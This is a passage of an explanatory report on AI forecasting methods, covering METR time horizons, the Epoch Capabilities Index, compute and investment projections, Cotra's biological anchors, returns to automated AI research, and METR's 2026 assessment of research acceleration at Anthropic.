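This is a fair reason not to publish a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists. On the standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is still 99% as fast as at the start. At 10% it is 90% as fast, so a doubling time of 131 days would become 146, well inside METR's confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023. The chart could therefore look much as it does now even if horizons were within a factor of ten of their limit.

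The data don't rule out the opposite error either. Suppose that the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, at which point the horizon would be infinite. In 2025 METR tried a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity at a fixed date, and found that the exponential fitted much better. But a speed-up that had only just begun would barely affect a fit to data that start in 2019.

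Nguyen and Fithian keep the exponential growth over time but question whether a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. They fit a flexible curve to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. The curve was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI than 3-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, and a steady doubling time need not mean steady progress in ability. Their curve also predicted the results of held-out AI runs better than a straight line did.

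### Percentage scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks report the percentage of problems solved, and extending those percentages in a straight line is misleading at both low and high scores. Suppose an AI's log-odds of success rise by one unit a year, giving yearly scores of about 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Progress appears to accelerate over the first four scores and slow down over the last four, although the underlying improvement is constant. A straight line through 27% and 50% also reaches 119% three years later. Converting scores to log-odds before extending them avoids these errors, and METR's curve already includes this conversion.

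The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, applies the same idea to many benchmarks at once. It uses item-response theory, which statisticians developed to compare people who have taken different exams. The theory assigns each AI an ability and each test item a difficulty, and the AI's chance of success on an item depends on how the two compare. Because the benchmarks overlap, a harder new one can replace an old one that has saturated. However, Nguyen and Fithian note that the index is harder to interpret than a time horizon. A forecaster can extend the ECI to 2031 but can't tell from the projected score what an AI with that score could do.

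Epoch AI found that growth on the ECI sped up around April 2024, which agrees with the faster trend in time horizons. The two measures aren't fully independent, since both rely on tasks with checkable answers. But the ECI covers many more tests, so the speed-up is unlikely to be a quirk of METR's tasks.

There may have been a second speed-up since. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that Anthropic's capabilities, measured on its internal version of the ECI, rose about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as they had before. The finding comes from METR, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most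 informative, so outsiders can't check the finding properly.

A trend can also break on one measure but not on others. OpenAI's figures for perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, have departed from their earlier trend, but the ECI and a second capability index, MCI, have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output. Until somebody settles the question, forecasters who extend perplexity will reach a different conclusion about whether progress has just sped up than those who extend the ECI.

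### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs. They come with full instructions and a definite standard of success, and they don't require knowledge of earlier conversations or a company's code. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer, rather than an experienced employee, could do in two hours. It also found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic marking.

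Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style 80% horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real-work horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimates the METR-style horizons from ECI scores instead of measuring them directly, so part of the gap may come from the conversion.

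A constant gap would be less damaging than it looks. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would trail the benchmark by about 20 months if the doubling time is four months, or about three years if it is seven months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-work horizon rose far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If so, real work has a longer doubling time than the benchmark, and forecasts based on the two will move further apart every year. Four months is a short time to establish a trend, and staff may have given the AI harder work as it improved, which would hold down the measured horizon. Still, if Naam is right, this objection would harm a ten-year forecast more than any other.

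Other evidence supports the gap's existence but doesn't establish its size. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, for its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

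AI may still be improving on such work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer, and METR says the trends were similarly exponential, though the time horizons differed. On designing evaluations, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas the best models a year earlier were clearly below it. But two verbal ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

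## Projecting computing power, money and algorithms

A fitted trend doesn't show when it will break, so some forecasters project the causes of AI progress instead. They estimate how much computing power (or compute) companies will have, what they can spend on it, and how efficiently their software will use it, then convert these estimates into capability. The estimates are fairly reliable up to about 2030, except those for software, but the conversion is much less reliable.

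### Scaling laws and effective compute

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its training data well. Researchers count the work in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate training compute to how well the finished model predicts. A common form is

L = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the prediction error, C is the training compute and E is the error that no amount of compute removes. If α is 0.05, ten times as much compute cuts the removable error by 11%, and the next 11% cut takes ten times as much again. Steady improvement therefore needs compute that keeps multiplying.

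Better software reduces the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a company trains with four times last year's compute, and its software needs a third as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

### How fast the inputs are growing

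Much of the public data comes from Epoch AI. The table combines Epoch AI's estimate of software progress with figures from its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), *AI scaling* and *AI data centers*.

| Input | Recent growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 4 to 5 times (few data since early 2025) |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times since 2024, against about 6 times in 2023 |
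| World stock of AI computing power | About 3 times in 2025 |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 1.7 times |
| Spending on compute by Anthropic and by OpenAI | 4 times and 3 times |
| Power capacity of the largest AI data centre | 2.3 times (doubling every ten months) |
| Efficiency of training software | 10 times (80% interval: 2 to 50) |

The leading companies' compute has grown faster than the chip supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's grows 2.5-fold, they will need all of it between mid-2029 and early 2030, and after that their compute can grow no faster than the world's.

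Software progress is by far the least certain input. One way to estimate it is to pick a level of capability, find successive models that reached it with less training compute, and fit a line through them, often using only a handful of points. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure from such lines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead uses the falling prices of open models, removes the effect of cheaper hardware, and arrives at about 3-fold a year. Epoch AI's interval runs from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, and after five years its two ends differ by a factor of nearly ten million.

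The price of using AI is easier to observe but reflects several causes. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. Cheaper chips account for part of that decline, so a forecaster who multiplies it by hardware growth counts the chip improvements twice.

### Carrying present growth to 2031 and 2036

Growth at the present rate soon leads to absurd numbers, and it is useful to see which one becomes absurd first. The example below rests on these assumptions:

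- The world had AI chips equal to 20 million Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) at the end of 2025. The stock triples in 2026 and then grows 2.5-fold a year, like recent chip sales.
- Capital spending on AI is $1 trillion in 2026. A dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, so spending has to grow by 2.5/1.3, or 1.92 times a year.
- World output is $110 trillion in 2026 and grows by 5% a year in money terms.
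- Each H100-equivalent needed 1.1 kilowatts at the end of 2025, as OpenAI's did, and computing power per watt rises by a third each year.
- The world's power stations go on producing about 3,500 gigawatts on average.
- The largest training run keeps a constant share of the stock, and its data grows with the square root of its compute, because researchers enlarge the model and the dataset together.

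| | 2026 | 2031 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of AI compute, in H100-equivalents | 60 million | 5.9 billion | 570 billion |
| Capital spending that year | $1 trillion | $26 trillion | $690 trillion |
| Spending as a share of world output | 0.9% | 19% | 390% |
| Electricity | 50 GW | 1,200 GW | 27,000 GW |
| Electricity as a share of present world generation | 1.4% | 33% | 770% |
| Training data for the largest run | 1 | 10 times | 98 times |
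| Effective compute, if software improves 3-fold a year | 1 | 24,000 times | 560 million times |
| Effective compute, if software improves 10-fold a year | 1 | 10 million times | 95 trillion times |

The projections in the 2036 column can't come true unless AI itself makes the economy grow enormously faster. Those in the 2031 column are hard to believe, though not strictly impossible.

Money is the first constraint on this path, with spending reaching 3% of world output in 2028 and 10% in 2030. By June 2026, according to Epoch AI, capital spending at five of the largest buyers, including Microsoft and Amazon, was on course to exceed the cash from their operations within months. Beyond that point, they have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings. Epoch AI thinks AI investment could double every year from about $1 trillion only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

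Electricity looks almost as bad in the table, but buyers can do more about it. The Information quotes an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. At $60 a megawatt-hour, a year's electricity for that gigawatt costs about half a billion dollars, so AI companies can outbid most other users or pay for their own power stations, though these take time to build. The same article gives a McKinsey projection of 156 GW of data-centre demand by 2030, while the example reaches about 620 GW by the end of that year, so McKinsey evidently doesn't expect present growth to last.

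Chips are the scarce input today. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, notes that the cost of renting an H100 rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, although better chips were available, and that the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only 20% a year. The chip industry has met AI's demand partly by making fewer chips for other uses. If each silicon wafer yields a third more computing power every year, AI's share of all wafers has to grow by 56% a year. That share would reach 100% in mid-2030 if it starts at 20%, or in early 2032 if it starts at 10%.

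Data is the hardest limit to predict. Ten times as much text may not exist by 2031, and the forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that human-written text will run short. But companies now also train models on text written by other models and on problems whose answers a program can check, so a shortage of human writing would not necessarily stop them.

These sums fit fairly well with Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which found that growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could feasibly continue until 2030. It listed a change in investor sentiment as one of the most likely reasons these trends might break sooner.

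### AGI by about 2030, or a slowdown

Some forecasters conclude from such limits that AGI will either arrive by about 2030 or take much longer. 80,000 Hours (2025) argued that bottlenecks would probably appear by 2030 and that progress could slow seriously if AGI had not arrived by then. Wiblin repeated the argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2026, adding that AI companies can divert chips and memory from phones and games only until they have taken most of that supply.

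A simple calculation shows how this could produce two clusters of dates. Suppose effective compute grows 12-fold a year until the end of 2030 (4-fold from hardware, 3-fold from software) and 2.6-fold a year afterwards (1.3-fold from hardware, 2-fold from software). A forecaster who thinks AGI needs a thousand times the effective compute of late 2026 would expect it in late 2029, before the slowdown. One who thinks it needs a billion times the late-2026 level would expect it in 2042, instead of 2035 had growth stayed at 12-fold a year.

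The same calculation shows that the argument does not imply a second peak in the forecast of one person who is unsure how much compute AGI needs. If every tenfold step from one to a trillion times today's level is equally likely to be the decisive one, the chance of AGI is 9% a year until 2030 and about 3.5% a year afterwards, with a median in early 2035.

Forecasters also disagree about how sharp the slowdown will be. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after some point between 2027 and 2029. Progress comparable to that of the six years after ChatGPT would then take another 20 to 25 years. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect an abrupt halt in 2029, because even with flat spending, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, newer chips would be better, and researchers could continue training new models.

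One reply to the bottleneck argument is that software can keep improving after hardware slows. Epoch AI observes that capabilities rose during the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. But some of the measured software gains may depend on scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If such gains make up most of software progress, slower growth in compute would also slow software progress. However, the experiments were tiny by current standards and left out improvements in data, which may matter more.

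Revenue is a stronger reply, at least for the next few years. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for data centres and chips that Anthropic planned when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Broadcom, which gains from the chip sales, guaranteed much of the debt, but investors also lent $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5% interest instead of the 5.75% charged with one. Stewart reports that by October 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion and OpenAI's was $40 billion.

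But revenue would have to grow about 250-fold to match the spending in the 2031 column, because Wiblin reckons that chips don't last long and data centres must therefore earn each year roughly what companies spend on them. An AI industry with revenue of $26 trillion would be doing a large part of the world's work, so something close to AGI would probably exist already. Revenue growth could therefore delay the slowdown from 2029 to perhaps 2032, but the slowdown would still come unless AI became very capable.

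The remaining reply is that AI will replace scarce human researchers and so speed up its own development. This would help software most, because automated researchers can't increase chip production without new factories. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a July 2026 report arguing that the difficulty of dividing up research and recombining the results could cap even this gain.

### Cotra's biological anchors

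The best-known forecast of this kind is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. She estimated when somebody would be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as profound an effect as the Industrial Revolution. She took this to mean world economic growth of 20 to 30% a year, a more demanding target than most definitions of AGI.

Nobody knew how much compute such a model would need, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. Epoch AI summarizes her six comparisons, or anchors. Two count all the computation that went into making an adult brain, one over a lifetime and the other over all of evolution. For the other four, she assumes that the AI will do about as much computation per second as a brain, then estimates how long its training must last. That estimate depends heavily on the "horizon length", roughly how much experience the AI needs before it is clear whether a change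 has improved it.

| Anchor | Median compute needed, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime, to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of days to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
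| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra gave the last 10% of the weight to the possibility that all six were too low. She then projected what a developer could afford. She assumed the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years, software efficiency would double every two to three years, and spending would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. Together, these assumptions gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. When she released the draft, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were "very much in flux".

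Cotra considered horizon length the largest uncertainty, and critics mocked the evolution anchor, which treats the average ancestor as a nematode worm, but neither made the forecast much less accurate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. The serious error was in her estimate of software progress, which she based mainly on one study of image recognition. In that study, the compute needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, and she assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower still. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

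According to measurements used in an engineer's later check, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year between 2020 and 2025, whereas Cotra's assumptions had implied about 3.6-fold. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and the most heavily weighted anchor is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, about 300 billion times as much. Developers would reach that anchor in 2041 if effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and in 2031 if it grew 10.7-fold.

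Later revisions moved in the same direction. By 2022, Cotra's own median was 2040. In 2023, Tom Davidson added AI's contribution to its own development and got 2043. In 2025, John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030. Many current forecasts are similar, but this is weak support for the model because Crox and the other forecasters were looking at the same fast growth. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of independent validation of influential models among the field's main weaknesses.

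Marius Hobbhahn, another critic of the model, objected that Cotra had entered software progress and chip prices as single values instead of ranges. Ranges would have given early dates more probability. Without them, the model put less than 10% on dates as early as the current median.

### From effective compute to doing a job

Even if somebody could predict effective compute in 2031 exactly, there would be no accepted rule for turning the figure into a statement such as "AI can do an accountant's job". Scaling laws predict a model's error in predicting text, and no formula connects that error to performance in accountancy. Cotra filled this gap with a comparison to the brain. Others use an intermediate measure such as the time horizon, which has its own problems, or judge how much better each generation of models seems.

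Growth in effective compute depends on the task. According to *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, the compute needed for a fixed score falls 2.5 to 3.5-fold a year on tests of general knowledge and text prediction, but apparently more than 10-fold in mathematics and coding. Over five years, a 3-fold annual gain compounds to 243-fold and a 10-fold gain to 100,000-fold. The same model in 2031 could therefore have about 400 times as much effective compute for programming as for general knowledge and text prediction. No one knows which rate applies to management or nursing, and Wiblin says it remains unclear how far training on problems with checkable answers improves other skills.

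He gives an example from the summer of 2026, when an AI system was managing a café in Stockholm a few weeks after OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. The system had hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply. It had also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that had no way to cook them, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Scaling laws can't be used to predict how much more compute an AI system would need to run the café without losing money.

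## Estimating how far AI will speed up AI research

Trend lines and compute projections assume that AI research will continue at roughly its present speed. But AI systems already do part of that research, and if they eventually do all of it, each improvement could bring the next one sooner. People who expect runaway superintelligence in the early 2030s think this feedback will be strong enough to keep progress accelerating. Most people who expect one of the slower futures think it will be too weak or will soon run into a limit.

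### When research feeds on its own results

The standard model comes from the economics of innovation. Let A be the software level, meaning how much a company gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let R be the research that goes into raising it. Then

growth rate of A = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ describes the return on extra research, and is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder further improvements become as the software gets better. While people do the research, better software does little to increase R, so growth slows unless the company keeps hiring.

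Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes this assumption too. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), which increases with A if λ > β. Researchers usually write the condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the "returns to research effort".

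With β = 1 and r = 1.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. These times have a finite sum, so if the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many doublings would take 46 months in total. If r is 0.7 instead, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before, so progress continues but slows. The last two columns of the table give times as multiples of the first doubling time.

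| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | First ten doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | 30 | Never finished |
| 1 | Equally long | 10 | Never finished |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 1.9 | 0.54 times as long | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Real software can't improve forever, so the last column only means that something outside the model has to stop the growth. If software could improve a thousandfold (ten doublings) before reaching its limit, it would get there at r = 1.2 in a little over half the time that steady growth would take, which is a fairly mild explosion. At r = 1.9 it would take about a fifth of the time.

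The model also assumes that AI can do every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) drops this assumption and finds that an explosion requires both that better software multiply the available AI labour fast enough and that the share of tasks only humans can do shrink fast enough. Research capacity grows at the slower of these two rates. If the first rate would give r = 1.2 and the second only 0.7, progress follows the 0.7 row.

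### Estimates of r

When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input, so researchers can estimate it from past data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that both have tripled every year, which gives r = 1, exactly on the threshold. But if software improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, r is about 2.1, and the ends of Epoch AI's wide interval give values of 0.6 and 3.6.

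*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty includes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that their measures of research input and output are very imperfect, so they want experiments instead of more historical data.

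Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else slowed it. The result is sensitive to r. With β = 1 and software that initially triples every year, the formula gives about four years for the tenfold speedup at r = 1.2 and eleven months at r = 1.9.

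AI doesn't yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also ask how strong the loop is now. By their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to an AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). With r = 1, acceleration sustains itself if those 4.5 points double the company's research effort, which requires each point to add roughly 15% to that effort. They then compare two Anthropic models 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI made research four times as productive over that range, as a survey of Anthropic's staff suggests, each point added about 9%.

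They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so by this calculation the loop was well short of sustaining itself. They also think each point now adds more than it used to. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Whether computing power for experiments blocks the loop

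AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If software improvements gave a company a thousand times as many AI researchers and no new chips, each would have a thousandth as much hardware to experiment on.

Whether limited compute would prevent an intelligence explosion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. Extra researchers can make up for missing compute in one version, but not in the version where useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, so the explosion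 fails there.

Nobody knows which version is right. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, and some past improvements have helped only at large scale. But researchers already extrapolate from very small models, and AI might find better ways to do so. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found improvements suited to large scale because companies kept buying more compute. In that case, researchers would look for a different kind of improvement if the supply of compute stopped growing. The paper suggests that an easy test would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

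Training time is another constraint. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more, and an AI can't help design its successor until its own training has finished. Companies could partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training.

Tom Davidson has tried to combine all this into one forecast of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from helping with research to far exceeding people at it. His 2023 model included chip research, spending and partial automation. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden consider only software and start from full automation. The outcome depends on how much automation speeds up research at first, on r, and on how far software is from its limits. They think the explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into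 less than one year, and they give a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time. So even people who take the loop seriously can doubt that it would deliver decades of progress in a few months.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether the loop has started is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026 and described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent from 12 August to 29 October at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models free of charge. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted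 use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR's headline figure is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the figure drops to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

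The result also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz points out that released models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the single jump a less convincing explanation.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast, which matches METR's guess, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. The same calculation gives only 1.3 when applied to the all-developer figure of 1.4.

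Readers can't check the 80%, because METR's reasons for it are among the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic told METR that it meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

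Anthropic's public statement was more cautious than its private one. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company said in August that AI had made its research much faster but had not yet doubled its speed. The fuller report that METR read in private gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic's safety policy requires it to treat progress as dramatically accelerated at a twofold speedup, provided AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning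 threshold.

Even a confirmed doubling would not prove that r exceeds 1. If AI suddenly multiplies a company's research effort, progress speeds up whatever r is, but at r = 0.7 the extra speed then fades as improvements get harder. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the similar, more general point that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and can begin to amplify itself before anyone sees it accelerate. The case for r > 1 will be much stronger if Anthropic's pace keeps rising in 2027 without a matching rise in staff and chips.

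### What the companies measure themselves

AI companies published several measures of automated research in 2026, and nearly all of them rose steeply. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

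Most of these figures measure how much AI the companies use, which can grow much faster than useful research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher gets done, though some METR colleagues disagree. If coding and the rest of the work matter equally, and researchers keep splitting their time evenly between them, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. If the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, the gain is smaller, and much of the new code may just test more ideas without finding more good ones.

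One of Anthropic's measures tests judgement instead of volume, by comparing AI's decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the models of 2025. This measure is more relevant to the forecasts, since a company can't automate its research without automating such choices. However, GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

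Staff surveys give the largest estimates of speedup and deserve the least weight. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited earlier METR work on the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

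### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

The AI Futures Project turns inputs like these into dates with a simulation called the AI Futures Model. It first estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, then simulates how AI speeds up the research that leads to later milestones. The simulation tracks both coding and "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. The first version, from December 2025, used METR's time horizon to make the compute estimate. In August 2026 the project added AI companies' revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes software engineers) as alternatives.

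A simple version of the coding-uplift method needs three numbers. Lifland and colleagues give Kokotajlo's median estimates for them: uplift is 2 in August 2026, its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and the Automated Coder arrives when uplift reaches 20. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. A starting uplift of 1.2, the top of METR's measured range, gives May 2029, while the 4 that Anthropic's staff reported gives autumn 2027. Disagreement over whether uplift starts at 1.2 or 4 therefore moves the date by less than two years, as long as everyone accepts the five-month doubling.

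The forecasts from the full model have moved more than that.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early 2032 | First version |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 | New METR tasks and AI models; faster assumed growth of time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Coding uplift and revenue added; software gains now need a training run to take effect |
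| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone, in 2027 | The same | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Over eight months, Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder moved about two years earlier. He and his colleagues attributed the April change partly to coding agents improving faster than they had expected. In August, they found that all three methods gave similar dates, and wrote that they felt somewhat more confident. But the methods differ mainly in where they place the Automated Coder. If the simulation underestimates how much AI is already speeding up research, all three can give similar but wrong dates.

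Less than three months later, METR's figures suggested that it had. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026 below 4%. One miss proves little, and the forecast was less far off if the true figure is nearer the 1.3 implied by all developers' models. Others had expected even less. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

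The authors reacted by abandoning the August dates. Kokotajlo had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%, and now all of them expected one in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They reached this by several routes:

- Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures for automated work gives late 2027.
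- Extending the speedup that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Extending the growth in how much each ECI point adds to research gives July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was already helping a year ago.
- Keeping only those runs of the August model that match METR's 1.7 gives a median of February 2027.

Most of these methods rely on data about one company over about a year, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The February date is especially weak because it comes from the small fraction of simulated futures that happened to fit. If the model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, discarding the other simulations won't correct the error. The estimated date was later when the simulations also had to match a speedup of 1.2 in May.

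They don't yet know what went wrong. They tried different parameter values and changes to the model's structure, but could not reach strong conclusions. One leading possible cause is how the model treats coding AI that is close to being an Automated Coder. Simplifying the model can also change its forecast a great deal. METR's *Notes* include a February 2026 version by Kwa that has only eight parameters and puts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. It predates most of the year's evidence, but so did Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts at the time, which were already between 2029 and 2032 for coding alone.

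### Superintelligence within a year, or a loop five times too weak

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She considers the assessment the most important news about AI risk in years. She argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must be speeding up researchers far more than twofold.

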